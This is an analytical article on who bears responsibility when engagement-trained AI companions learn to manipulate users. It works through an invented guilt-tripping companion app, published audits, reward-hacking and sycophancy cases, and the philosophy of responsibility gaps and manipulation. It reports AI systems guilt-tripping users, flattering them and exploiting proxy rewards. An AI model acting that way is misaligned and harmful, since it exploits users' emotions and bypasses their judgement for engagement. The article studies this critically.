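# Who is responsible when an AI system learns to manipulate people

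## How a system learns influence that nobody programmed

Many AI systems that talk to people or choose what they see learn their behaviour through training. A company chooses a measure, such as minutes of use, and an automatic process adjusts the system to increase it. The system can learn to influence people's feelings and decisions in ways that no employee programmed or requested. If this causes harm, the company may say it neither intended nor foresaw that influence. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers disagree about how much that excuses the company.

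In this invented case, a large AI firm trains a language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, and licenses it to other businesses. A small company uses the model to build a companion app, where users pay a monthly fee to chat with an artificial friend that remembers them. The company earns more when people keep talking, so it tunes the model on its own users' chats to make conversations longer. Some months later, a lonely user says good night, and the companion replies, "I suppose I'll just sit here in the dark until you want me again." The user feels guilty and stays another half hour. Nobody at either company wrote that line or asked for the companion to make users feel guilty.

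The AI firm is the developer, which builds the model. It chose the text the model learned language from, the safety training, and the terms on which other companies may adapt the model. The small company is the deployer, which puts the model into a product. It chose the market, the metric to raise, the conversations to learn from, and the release date. It also did some of a developer's work by changing the model, and the two roles often overlap this way in practice. The user chose to install the app and talk to it, but she did not choose the objective and has probably never heard of it.

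Some real products show similar behavior. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had a program hold short chats with six popular companion apps and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, between 13.5% and 59% of the replies used guilt, hints of a secret or a similar tactic to keep the user from leaving. The sixth, a wellness app, produced no such replies. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults about their romances with AI companions and found that some companions claimed to need the user's care, though the sample is too small to show how common this is. Both studies examined what the apps produced and not how the companies made them, so they cannot show whether the apps learned this behavior or the companies wrote it into the companions' instructions.

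### Training and written rules

In conventional software, a programmer who wanted to make users feel guilty for leaving would write a rule, such as printing one of five sad sentences when the user types "good night". Anyone with access to the code could find the rule, ask who added it, and delete it.

A language model's behaviour, including how it says goodbye, comes from billions of numbers called weights rather than from a line that someone wrote for the occasion. Together, the weights determine how likely each possible next word is. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the maker of ChatGPT changes them. The company starts with a model that has already learned from a large amount of text and trains it on examples of good answers. It then applies reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, the company uses reward signals to rate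 them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. The cycle repeats thousands of times.

In the invented app, the rating is the length of the conversation. One evening the model answers a good night with "Sleep well", and the conversation ends there. On another evening it produces, more or less by chance, a reply that sounds hurt, and the user writes four more messages to make up for it. The second reply scores higher, so the training update makes hurt replies to goodbyes slightly more likely for every user. Enough of these small changes add up to a habit. The hurt reply came from human writing, which is full of people pleading with someone not to leave. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that models trained to imitate human text seem to pick up its manipulative behaviour too.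 Tuning for length then only has to favour something the model could already produce.

The learning need not change the language model's weights. The closest published counterpart to the invented app comes from Chai Research, whose companion app Chai was one of the six in the audit. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tuned GPT-J 6B, another group's language model, on novels. For each message, the chatbot drafted four replies and a separate reward model picked the one to send. The reward model had learned from millions of past exchanges which replies kept users writing.

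Selection alone can make manipulation much more common. Suppose that one draft in twenty contains a guilt-inducing plea and that the reward model always prefers such a draft. The chance of at least one plea among four drafts is 1 − 0.95⁴, about 19%, so users see pleas nearly four times as often as the chatbot drafts them. With sixteen drafts, the chance is 56%. These rates are made up, but Chai used this procedure. Irvine and colleagues tried sixteen drafts and got longer conversations, but stayed with four because of cost and delay. In the audit two years later, Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes among the five apps that produced any. The app may have changed considerably by then, but selecting for engagement evidently does not determine how bad the result will be.

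### Proxy metrics

Chai's engineers wanted a chatbot that people enjoy. Server logs don't record enjoyment, so the engineers used proxy metrics, which are measurable stand-ins for it. Mean conversation length is the average number of messages a user sends per session. The retry rate is the share of replies that users asked to replace. Retention is the share of users still active a given number of days, usually thirty, after their first conversation. Irvine and colleagues openly state the assumption behind these metrics, which is that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and come back.

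The stand-ins do not even agree with each other. In a thirty-day test, a reward model that predicted whether the conversation would continue lengthened conversations by 23.6% and raised retention by 12.1%. Another, which predicted whether the user would accept the reply without a retry, lengthened conversations by only 3.6% and raised retention by 24.7%. A company that tunes for length may therefore get less of the loyalty for which it wanted length in the first place. Length also counts a guilty half hour exactly as it counts a happy one. When De Freitas and his co-authors tried manipulative goodbyes on volunteers, people stayed longer, and enjoyment did not explain it. Curiosity and anger did. (Guilt did not either, though these were single fifteen-minute chats with a stranger, which is a poor test of what happens after months of companionship.)

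Businesses tune AI systems for engagement, measured by time spent, messages, clicks and return visits. They also tune for conversion, the share of people who take a step the business wants, such as buying or subscribing. A shopping assistant tuned for conversion scores the same whether a customer bought a coat because they needed it or because the assistant falsely hinted that it was the last one.

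Recommendation systems, which choose the next video or post, worked this way long before chatbots did. Their score comes from clicks, likes or watch time. Carroll and colleagues suggest that such a system might score best by steering people into a long video series, because viewers who have already spent hours on it feel they must finish. They say that training creates an incentive for a behaviour whenever the behaviour would raise the system's reward. The system may still never act on that incentive, for instance because it has too little data or the training is too short.

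Training on ratings can also produce behavior nobody programmed, though ratings look safer than minutes of use because users give them on purpose. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a large-scale test at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on a reply, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. Engineers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then used its predictions, along with scores for helpfulness and safety, to train a language model. In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them. It also used the word "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.72%, and in some conversations repeated it turn after turn in response to gibberish. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because people tend to give one as a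 pleasant chat ends.

The companion app was rewarded for long conversations and learned to hold on to people who wanted to leave, while Meta's model was rewarded for hearts and learned to say goodbye to people who may have wanted to stay. Nobody specified either behaviour, but the choice of metric strongly influenced which one appeared.

### What "learned on its own" means

When a company says its system learned something on its own, it is claiming only that nobody specified the behaviour, which is often true. Much learned behaviour is harmless or even welcome. *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that chatbots trained to make users laugh became unusually supportive and cheerful. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a stranger case. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models often put goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI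 traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, which it had unknowingly given high rewards for mentioning such creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of responses but two thirds of the goblin mentions. A feedback loop in training carried the habit into other modes.

Nobody at OpenAI wanted the goblins, but people there designed the personality and built the reward for it, and they removed that reward once they had found the cause. Saying that a system learned something "on its own" leaves out such decisions. In the invented app, too, people chose conversation length as the objective, fed in lonely users' chats, and released the result.

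OpenAI's account of a more serious episode describes similar choices. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI had not intended this. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but trial users rated it well and OpenAI released it. The company later called that the wrong decision.

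"Nobody specified it" is also a weaker claim than "nobody foresaw it" or "nobody noticed it". An engineer may predict a behaviour she never requests. Once someone at the companion company has read the wounded goodbyes in the logs, leaving them in the product is a choice, however they got there. Carroll and colleagues speak of a system's "intent" in a technical sense, and add that this does not absolve designers, who remain responsible for the safety of what they build. That is reasonable, but "responsible" can mean several things, and the companies' defence works against only some of them.

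### Four questions in the word "responsible"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated several senses of the word "responsibility". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts his scheme to AI systems and distinguishes causal responsibility, the responsibilities of a role, legal liability and moral responsibility. Each of these four senses raises its own question about the companion app.

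Porter and colleagues count something as a cause of harm if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the harm. By that test, the harm done by the app has many causes, including the developer's model, the deployer's tuning, the lack of a check before release and the user's loneliness. The AI system is also a cause, but on their account it cannot bear moral or legal responsibility, because it cannot choose to act otherwise and no legal system treats it as a person.

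A person deserves blame only if they helped to cause the harm, could have done otherwise (the control condition), were in a position to foresee the harm (the knowledge condition), and fell short of the care they owed to others. People who say "We neither intended nor foresaw it" are arguing that they don't deserve blame. If everyone involved can truthfully say this, and the harm still seems to call for someone to answer for it, philosophers call the result a responsibility gap.

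The duty to explain and correct manipulation comes with a position and does not depend on proof of fault. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, includes in the dimensions of responsibility a duty of care for certain tasks and an obligation to justify one's conduct with good reasons. The companion company holds the logs and sets the objective, so it has to find out why its product makes people feel guilty, tell users, and retrain it, even if every employee was careful. The developer may have to help, since it knows things about the underlying model that the company cannot see. Porter and colleagues add that a duty should be one its holder can carry out. Lonely users told by a notice to manage their own attachment probably could not do so.

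The law decides who must pay, sometimes regardless of blame. Negligence requires that the defendant caused the harm by breaking a duty of care. Strict product liability can make a careful manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, and vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong. Porter and colleagues treat causing the harm as a necessary condition of liability in general, but this fits vicarious liability poorly, because the employer may have done nothing beyond employing the person responsible.

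A company that did not foresee that its system would learn to manipulate people may have a good answer to a charge of blame, but this does not excuse it from explaining and repairing its product. Whether it defeats a user's claim for money depends on the law the user sues under.

Learned manipulation then raises three questions. The first is whether there is a gap, a harm for which no one meets the conditions of blame, or whether the harm can always be traced to someone's choices of objective, data and release. The second is whether the harm was predictable, in that a reasonable company would have expected tuning for length or sales to teach a system to manipulate people through guilt. The third is how to divide responsibility, in each of its senses, among the developer, the deployer and the user.

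## The responsibility gap and the case against it

A philosophical argument supports the claim that a company is blameless if it neither intended nor foresaw what its system learned. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines will cause harms for which it would be unjust to blame anyone. He was writing about robots and lifts, and most of the debate since has concerned weapons, cars and medical diagnosis. Much, but not all, of that debate also applies to a companion app that makes people feel guilty for leaving.

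### The argument for a gap

Matthias starts with ordinary machines, which come with a manual that describes what they will do. An owner who switches one on accepts responsibility for what follows. Someone who burns down the house with a properly working candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode. This division of responsibility breaks down when a machine goes on learning after it is sold, since nobody can write a complete manual for it.

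In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift's settings had changed since it left the factory. In another, a robot dog learns by trial and error to gallop, because galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a child. The dog is more like the companion app than the lift is. Its makers wanted better performance and it learned to gallop, much as the company wanted long conversations and its app learned to use guilt.

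With one premise added that Matthias did not argue for, about the machine itself, the reasoning has five steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, in principle, predict or control what it will do in use.
3. It is therefore unjust to hold them responsible for what it does.
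4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible, even where the harm seems to call for someone to answer for it.

Matthias supports premise 2 with a history of programming, in which engineers moved from written rules to neural networks, systems of weights that they can only test. If the network keeps learning while in use, even those tests go out of date, and learning by trial and error guarantees some errors. He concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning of the dangers. He also insists that society cannot do without learning machines, because simpler programs cannot explore planets, control traffic or diagnose disease. That argument would be hard to apply to a companion app tuned for conversation length.

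*Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) gives the argument for premise 4. Today's AI systems have no intentions, do not respond to moral reasons and have no wishes about what sort of person to be, so they lack the kind of control that blame requires. Blaming one would be like King Xerxes whipping the sea for bad weather. Engineers could retrain the companion with a penalty for acting hurt when users say goodbye, but Goetze compares that to retraining a badly raised dog.

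Robert Sparrow's 2007 article "Killer Robots" applied the argument to autonomous weapons and treated the gap as a reason not to build them. John Danaher described a narrower "retribution gap" in 2016. People who suffer harm often want to punish someone, but in these cases the machine cannot deserve punishment and its makers do not deserve it. Danaher worried that victims would look for a scapegoat.

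### Four gaps in the companion app

The gap Matthias described was mainly a shortage of people to blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility that can be missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace the gaps to organisations, secrecy and professional habits as well as to machine learning, and point out that a bureaucracy or a corporation can produce a shortage of people to blame without any AI.

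A culpability gap exists when people cause harm and each has a legitimate excuse. At the companion company, the engineer who set the reward may never have seen a hurt reply. The manager who approved the release may have seen only retention charts, and the developer may not have known that anyone would tune its model for length. AI adds to such excuses by making the result harder to predict.

Moral accountability is the everyday duty to explain one's reasons to other people. When the user asks why her AI companion told her it would sit in the dark, nobody can find the answer by inspecting the model's weights. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot explain an AI system's diagnosis to a patient, and add that companies often keep their systems closed to outsiders for commercial reasons. The company behind the companion can explain more than the doctor can. It can tell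 the user that training rewarded replies that kept people writing, which explains why the companion tends to say such things, though not why it said that particular sentence.

Public accountability is the duty of officials to explain their actions to a public forum, so it applies to a private app only by extension. If a city's social services gave the companion to lonely pensioners, the city would have to explain to its residents how the companion treats the pensioners. It might find that only a private supplier could provide that explanation.

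Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote the good of the people a product affects. A gap appears when those who build or use the product do not recognise this duty, or lack the skill or motivation to carry it out. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a manager who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that limiting their effects on well-being is not her job. Such a manager could easily be in charge of growth at the companion company. Her sincerity would help explain why nobody checked for manipulative replies before release, but it would be a poor excuse.

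### Control over the decision to release

One reply challenges the control requirement in premise 1. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, considers a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She has no control during the seizure, but most people would still hold her responsible because she knew one might come, could weigh that risk against her wish to drive, and got into the car. The chapter applies the same reasoning to a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon.

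*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a similar view held by Ezio Di Nucci, that someone who delegates a task to an AI system keeps full responsibility for the outcome. On this view, a hospital that uses AI to run a lottery for scarce treatment is as responsible for the result as if its staff had thrown darts at a board.

The handbook chapter names the user as the most obvious culprit when an autonomous system does harm. That fits a commander, but the companion harms its own user. The company's decision to reward length and release the result is the one that resembles getting into the car.

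Lang and colleagues, who believe in the gap, answer that the hospital had already decided how to allocate treatment and left only the draw to the machine. In their own case, a radiologist suspects cancer but defers to an AI system that is usually more accurate than he is. The system wrongly reports a benign tumour, and the patient dies. Because the system supplied part of the judgement, they think it unfair to put all the blame on the radiologist. The companion company could make a similar argument, since it gave its system the task of keeping people talking and never decided how. But the radiologist deferred for the patient's sake to a system with a good record on the question he was asking, while the company left the means open for the sake of revenue.

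A better answer is that the driver knew about her epilepsy. If the seizure had been her first, hardly anyone would blame her for the crash. The argument from control therefore depends on what the person knew, and *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* accepts this. It denies that lack of control alone creates a responsibility gap, but allows that there may be a gap where the consequences were unforeseeable.

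### Predicting the kind of harm

Premise 2 is plainly true of details. No one at the companion company could have predicted the line about sitting in the dark. But according to the handbook chapter, detail is the wrong standard. The owner of a self-driving car does not know when or where it will hit someone, but the kinds of accident are limited and familiar, and an owner who has never thought about them should have. Daniel Tigard, who wrote "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021), is also what Lang and colleagues call a denier, since he holds that a human is still responsible for what AI does.

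Matthias anticipated part of this. He writes that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, errors are still possible, so the figure does not help settle who is responsible. But he demands too much certainty. Carelessness is nearly always a matter of odds, and people blame a drunk driver even though he could not have predicted whether he would hit anyone.

The gap theorists have a stronger argument about what counts as enough care. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in a 2016 article on military robots, had argued that bridges sometimes collapse through nobody's fault, and that society rightly accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that the comparison assumes what it needs to prove, because engineers know what reasonable care for a bridge looks like, but it is disputed whether anyone can set such a standard for systems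 with emergent behaviour. Lang and colleagues similarly argue that meeting an accepted error rate does not prove that the rate is morally good enough, whether a factory accepts 2.5% defective goods or a hospital accepts a diagnostic system that is wrong 2.5% of the time.

All these cases involve errors that their makers were trying to reduce. The lift is judged by waiting time, so leaving an executive stranded counts as a failure, as does a missed tumour for the diagnostic system. More training would make the lift's mistake rarer. The companion's hurt goodbye, however, counts as a success by the measure used to train it, so more training would make such pleas more common. Matthias's point that trial and error must include errors may hold for lifts, but it does little to excuse a company whose training was working as designed.

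The companion is also easier to test than a machine that never stops learning. The company releases a version whose weights stay the same until the next round of tuning, so there is time to say goodbye to it a few thousand times and read the replies. De Freitas and colleagues found manipulative replies this way from outside the companies. Such a test would not catch everything, because the companion remembers its users and may answer a long-standing one differently, and testers have to think of trying goodbyes in the first place. Lang and colleagues defend the responsibility gap, but they still hold those who adopt an opaque system responsible for choosing to use something they only partly understand. A company that could have tested its companion and did not has made the same choice, with less excuse than a hospital that adopts such a system.

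### Whether a gap would matter

Some philosophers accept the conclusion and see little wrong with it. Königs argued in 2022 that responsibility gaps, if they exist, need not trouble us much. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives two reasons. Punishment serves to prevent the harm from happening again, but a programmer may be able to do that by repairing the system. Punishment also affirms the victim's worth, but people can do that in other ways, such as by holding a funeral.

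Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that the position makes no sense, because calling something a gap in responsibility already implies that something needed is missing. This objection is about wording, so an opponent could avoid it by picking another word. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci have the more practical worry that the more easily people escape blame, the less reason they have to take care and the less likely victims are to receive compensation.

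Repairing a system prevents a repetition only if someone wants to repair it. A carmaker has its own reasons to fix cars that crash, because crashes lose it customers. The company behind the companion app earns money from the half hour that a user stays because they feel guilty, so without the prospect of blame or a penalty it may have no commercial reason to change anything.

### Responsibility without blame

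Goetze accepts that nobody may be to blame but argues that someone is still responsible. He starts from the ordinary practice of answering for others. When a child pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner, the parents apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger might, we would think they didn't understand what being a parent involves. Goetze calls this relation "moral entanglement", which holds when it is unclear where one's own agency ends and another's behaviour begins.

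Engineers are entangled with their systems in this way because they choose the training data, write the reward function, and decide when training is complete. Their profession also ties them to these systems, since they are usually best placed to anticipate and correct harm. Taking responsibility can mean apologising, explaining, compensating victims, changing the system or giving up the project. Goetze does not think strict liability can substitute for this, because the rule varies from country to country and gives no guidance on how to regard or treat the person who pays.

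A gap theorist can accept all of this, because Goetze does not dispute premises 1 to 4 and concedes that blame is missing. Another difficulty is that Goetze makes the strength of the duty depend on how central the connection is to a person's identity. Weak entanglement gives only a reason to act, while strong entanglement creates an obligation. An engineer who regards the companion app as just a job would then owe its users less than a colleague who loves the work. It seems better to base the duty on what people chose and what they can still change, which Goetze's list of engineering decisions would support.

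Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), goes further and claims that AI produces too much responsibility. He means answerability, the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to those it has harmed. In his view, a person is answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. He borrows Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who takes every care and still runs over a child. The driver deserves no blame, but he would wrong the parents again if he shrugged and called it bad luck. He owes them an account of what happened and some assurance that he took care.

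When an AI system does harm, many people meet both conditions, including engineers, testers, designers, executives and sometimes users. Kiener argues that each of them is answerable for the whole harm, not just a share of it. If two people's innocent choices would each have been enough to crash a car, both must answer for the whole crash. If the crash needed both choices, both must still answer, though one may have a stronger duty to do so than the other. The only people who don't have to answer are those whose contribution played no part in the harm, such as the designer of a faulty backup that never had to switch on.

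With so many people answerable, victims cannot in practice question them all, and picking out a few would be arbitrary. Kiener suggests that someone suitably placed can volunteer to take responsibility. He had explored this idea in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, where he asks whether a person can take responsibility simply by declaring it. The companion company's chief executive could do this, and users would then not have to work out which engineer to contact.

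The obvious objection is that being answerable for a harm is not the same as being to blame for it. Kiener replies that a responsibility gap exists only where responsibility is both absent and needed. The movements of the planets leave no gap, because nobody needs to be responsible for them. If people had a fair and workable practice of answering for AI, he sees no further need for blame unless the answers revealed a fault, and he challenges gap theorists to name such a need. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci had already named several, including deterrence, public condemnation of the wrong, and compensation. Answering also demands little. A lorry driver, who gains nothing from an accident, may have only a sincere "I did my best" to offer, but a company that profits from the behaviour it is explaining could keep explaining it for years without stopping it.

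### Influence instead of a crash

Kiener mentions conversational AI that manipulates children, but he develops his argument using self-driving cars. A car crash has a time, a place and a victim who knows about it, while harm by influence often has none of these. This difference affects the arguments both for and against a responsibility gap.

The companion's plea affects the user's evening only if she decides to stay, whereas a car injures a cyclist whatever the cyclist decides. The company can therefore point to her as another person in the causal chain, one who was free to close the app. Sometimes that is a fair point, since people also stay in conversations because they enjoy them. But the company trained the companion on what makes users stay, so it cannot treat her decision as an independent cause of the harm. Her choice counts more in the company's favour if the reply informed her judgement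 than if it bypassed it.

The harm is also spread thinly over many people. Few would complain about losing half an hour of sleep, and Kiener's practice normally begins with a victim who demands an answer. But large numbers also make the harm easier to predict, which counts against the company. Suppose that one goodbye in twenty gets a hurt reply and that users say good night 100,000 times in an evening. Nobody can tell which users will get one, but if the replies are independent of each other, there will be about 5,000 hurt replies, and on nineteen evenings out of twenty the count will fall within 140 of that number. Matthias dismissed statistics because they cannot settle what one lift will do to one executive. When the harm consists of thousands of small pushes, the total matters, and the company can predict it closely once it has measured the rate.

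Users may never notice the manipulation. Someone who stays up late because her AI companion pleads with her to stay may think it is being affectionate, and she has no way of knowing that thousands of others got a similar plea that night. Only the company can see the pattern in its logs. A duty to apologise or explain after harm is discovered achieves little if the company doesn't want to look for it, so for this kind of harm the duty has to begin with searching.

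### What remains of the gap

The general conclusion that nobody is responsible for what a learning system does is too strong. The company controlled the system's objective and its release. It could not predict individual replies, but that does not excuse it for a pattern of manipulation that its own metric rewarded and a simple test could have revealed.

A real gap in blame remains where the company could not reasonably have expected that kind of influence, tested with care, and acted as soon as it found a problem in the logs. The gap covers the period between release and discovery, and it is much more plausible for the first product of its type than for later ones. A gap can also remain for individual employees if each saw only some of the warning signs and they never shared what they knew, although the company may still be at fault for keeping those employees apart.

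These replies narrow the gap in explanation but don't close it. The company can tell a user what training rewarded and how often the behaviour occurs, but not why she got a particular sentence on a particular night. The replies do least about the gap in active responsibility. Most of them concern who must answer once harm has happened, and none would make a manager who thinks well-being is somebody else's job open the logs.

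## Manipulation without an intention to manipulate

The company could deny that the companion's guilt trips were manipulation at all. Many philosophers hold that manipulation requires an intention to manipulate. The company might say that a language model has no intentions, and that the company itself wanted long conversations but never asked the model to use guilt. It would follow that nobody manipulated the user who stayed up late, and that there is no wrong for anyone to answer for.

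The ordinary use of the word "manipulation" counts against the company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten tactics that people commonly call manipulation, including making someone feel guilty for a preference and making it clear that you will sulk if they act on it. "I suppose I'll just sit here in the dark" comes close to doing both. But the encyclopedia's examples all involve an imaginary man called Irving, who has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons and wants another way to change her mind, and it is much less clear that a trained system wants anything.

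The company's last step fails whichever definition of manipulation is right, because a company can wrong users without manipulating them. A driver who hits a cyclist through inattention has wronged him, even though she has not assaulted him. Whether the conduct counts as manipulation still matters, because manipulation interferes with a person's judgement. A user could complain of that even if the extra half hour did her no other harm.

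### What each account needs from the influencer

The best-known view in writing about technology is that manipulation is hidden influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it, as Carroll and colleagues report, as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Influence is covert when the target is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. A trained system's influence can be covert without anyone trying to hide it, because few users know how the system works or what its training rewarded. It is harder to show that the influence is intentional, since the system has no known plan to conceal anything. But the company that trained it knows what it rewarded, and if it keeps that from users, the company is hiding the influence.

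Guilt trips are a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden, because people usually notice them. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows an example from Anne Barnhill. A father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She may see what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. A defender of the hidden-influence view can reply that she either could not resist, which would make it coercion, or gave in to a bad reason. Klenk also objects, independently of the example, that on this view an influence stops being manipulation once the victim sees through it, so whether the influencer manipulated anyone depends on how alert the victim was. Governments would then be tempted to educate the public instead of restraining the manipulators. With a companion app, that would mean teaching lonely users to distrust a companion they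 regard as a friend.

A weaker version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Radim Belohrad, requires only that the intention behind the influence be hidden. The user can see the plea without seeing that it helps the company make money. This version fits the case better, but the hidden intention is again the company's.

Robert Noggle's 1996 account treats manipulation as trickery, in which the influencer tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards the influencer thinks they should meet. On this account, the father does not manipulate his daughter if he sincerely thinks she ought to feel guilty. The account requires more of the influencer than any other here, because the influencer must have a view about what the target should feel and try to lead her away from it. A language model may well answer, if asked, that nobody needs to feel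 guilty about going to bed, but that does not show that any such judgement played a part in the hurt reply.

Noggle's 2025 book *Manipulation* defines manipulation as influence that introduces a mistake into a person's mental states or processes. Taken by itself, this definition concerns only how the influence works, so an app could manipulate someone without intending anything. The user's guilt is such a mistake, because nobody is actually sitting in the dark.

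In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk argues that the 1996 account misses clear cases of manipulation. A politician who cares nothing for the environment wins votes with good arguments for protecting it, without needing the voters to reason badly. A cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where pupils will reach for it wants them to eat well, and if they choose thoughtlessly, that is a side effect. On Klenk's definition, someone acts manipulatively if they aim to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregard whether the method reveals any reasons that person may have for it. They would have used the method even if it revealed none. Marcia Baron similarly holds that a manipulator need not be aware of any intention to manipulate, and needs only an aim and recklessness about how to reach it.

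The companion company meets both parts of Klenk's definition. It wants people to stay, and its reward scores a reply that offers a good reason for staying the same as one that makes leaving feel cruel. Whether the app itself meets the definition is harder to decide. Klenk doubts that machines can aim to reveal reasons at all, since most of them do not even understand causes. He took that premise from a 2018 book, and it is less secure for language models that can explain causes and reasons on request. If he is right, any machine that sets out to influence people does so carelessly, and the definition no longer distinguishes an app that acts hurt when a user says goodbye from one that reminds a user to take their pills.

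Klenk can accept such a broad account of manipulation because he does not treat it as wrong by definition. He thinks parents often manipulate their small children, and often permissibly. So a critic who calls the company manipulative in his sense still has to explain what it did wrong. In the companion's case that is not difficult, since the method relied on a false impression that someone was suffering and served the company's interests against the user's.

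Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, applies a stricter definition to chatbots. It requires an intention to change a decision, an incentive to do so, and deniability. The incentive may come from another person or process, so the company's revenue could supply it, and an influence that nobody programmed is easy to deny. The obstacle is intention, since Krook concedes that it may be impossible to prove in criminal law that an AI system has criminal intent. Yet he calls the death of a Belgian man, whose widow blames his six weeks of conversations with a chatbot, an almost textbook example of AI manipulation. These positions are consistent only if the intention required for manipulation is something less than criminal intent.

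### A test of intent that does not require a mind

Carroll and colleagues compare definitions of manipulation along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They do not settle on a definition.

Engineers can look for an incentive to manipulate by drawing a causal diagram. In the companion app, the reply affects the user's guilt, her guilt affects how many messages she sends, and the number of messages determines the reward. Because a path runs from the system's choice to its reward through her guilt, the system has an incentive to control her guilt. The diagram can mislead if the engineers choose the wrong variables. It also has to cover the training data as well as the reward, since a model can learn to manipulate by imitation. A system may have an incentive and never act on it. A network with random weights could also produce manipulative text without any incentive, though this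 is extremely unlikely.

Intent, in the technical sense that Carroll and colleagues give the word, separates flukes from systematic patterns. A system intends a behaviour if, in producing it, the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They say explicitly that this implies nothing about minds or moral status. They also describe two ways to make the idea precise. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner count an action as intended, roughly, if the agent performed it, could have done something else, and could expect no better result from any alternative, judged by the agent's own model of the world and its own goals. Henry Ashton's most basic definition has four conditions:

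1. The system had alternatives.
2. It can observe whether the result occurs.
3. It foresees that the action will cause the result.
4. The result benefits it.

The companion could have answered the user's goodbye with "Sleep well" instead of a hurt reply. It can observe the result because it reads her next message, and her staying raised the reward in training. Whether it intended to manipulate her then depends on whether it predicted that a hurt reply would make her stay. The model may have learned only that hurt replies go with goodbyes, much as a person says "bless you" after a sneeze without predicting anything.

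Chai's procedure, in which a reward model picked the draft most likely to keep the user writing, comes closer to meeting the test. The combined system chose among drafts by their expected effect, so in the technical sense it arguably intended to keep people writing. It did not intend to make them feel guilty, because nothing in the procedure had to represent guilt. A person who says whatever will stop a friend from leaving, without thinking about how the words work, is in the state of mind Baron describes.

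For a model that writes its replies directly, researchers would need experiments. Carroll and colleagues point to work by Zachary Kenton and others, who define an agent roughly as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Engineers could test the companion by simulating users who close the app as soon as it tries to make them feel guilty. If the companion kept pleading with them, it would probably have only a habit. If it stopped pleading within a single conversation and began to hint at a secret instead, it would be changing its tactics to keep the user, which is good evidence of intent in this sense. A change of tactics after retraining on the simulated users would be weaker evidence, since the training process might account for the whole change.

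Researchers could also look inside the model for a pattern of activity that tracks whether the user is about to leave, and check whether altering that pattern changes the reply. This search may fail even if the model does plan, because the model may use different concepts from people, and its planning would then not look like planning to influence anyone's feelings. Carroll and colleagues found no agreement on how to measure intent or how much of it should count.

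Covertness is also hard to measure, because asking people whether a system influenced them makes them more likely to say yes. It is also unclear what a person must be unaware of for influence to count as covert, since someone may know that a recommender is at work but know nothing about how it was trained. Carroll and colleagues classify influence that a person does notice too neatly, as persuasion if she assents to it and coercion if she does not. The companion's user notices her guilt and half resents it, so she has not fully assented, but she has not been coerced either, because she can still close the app.

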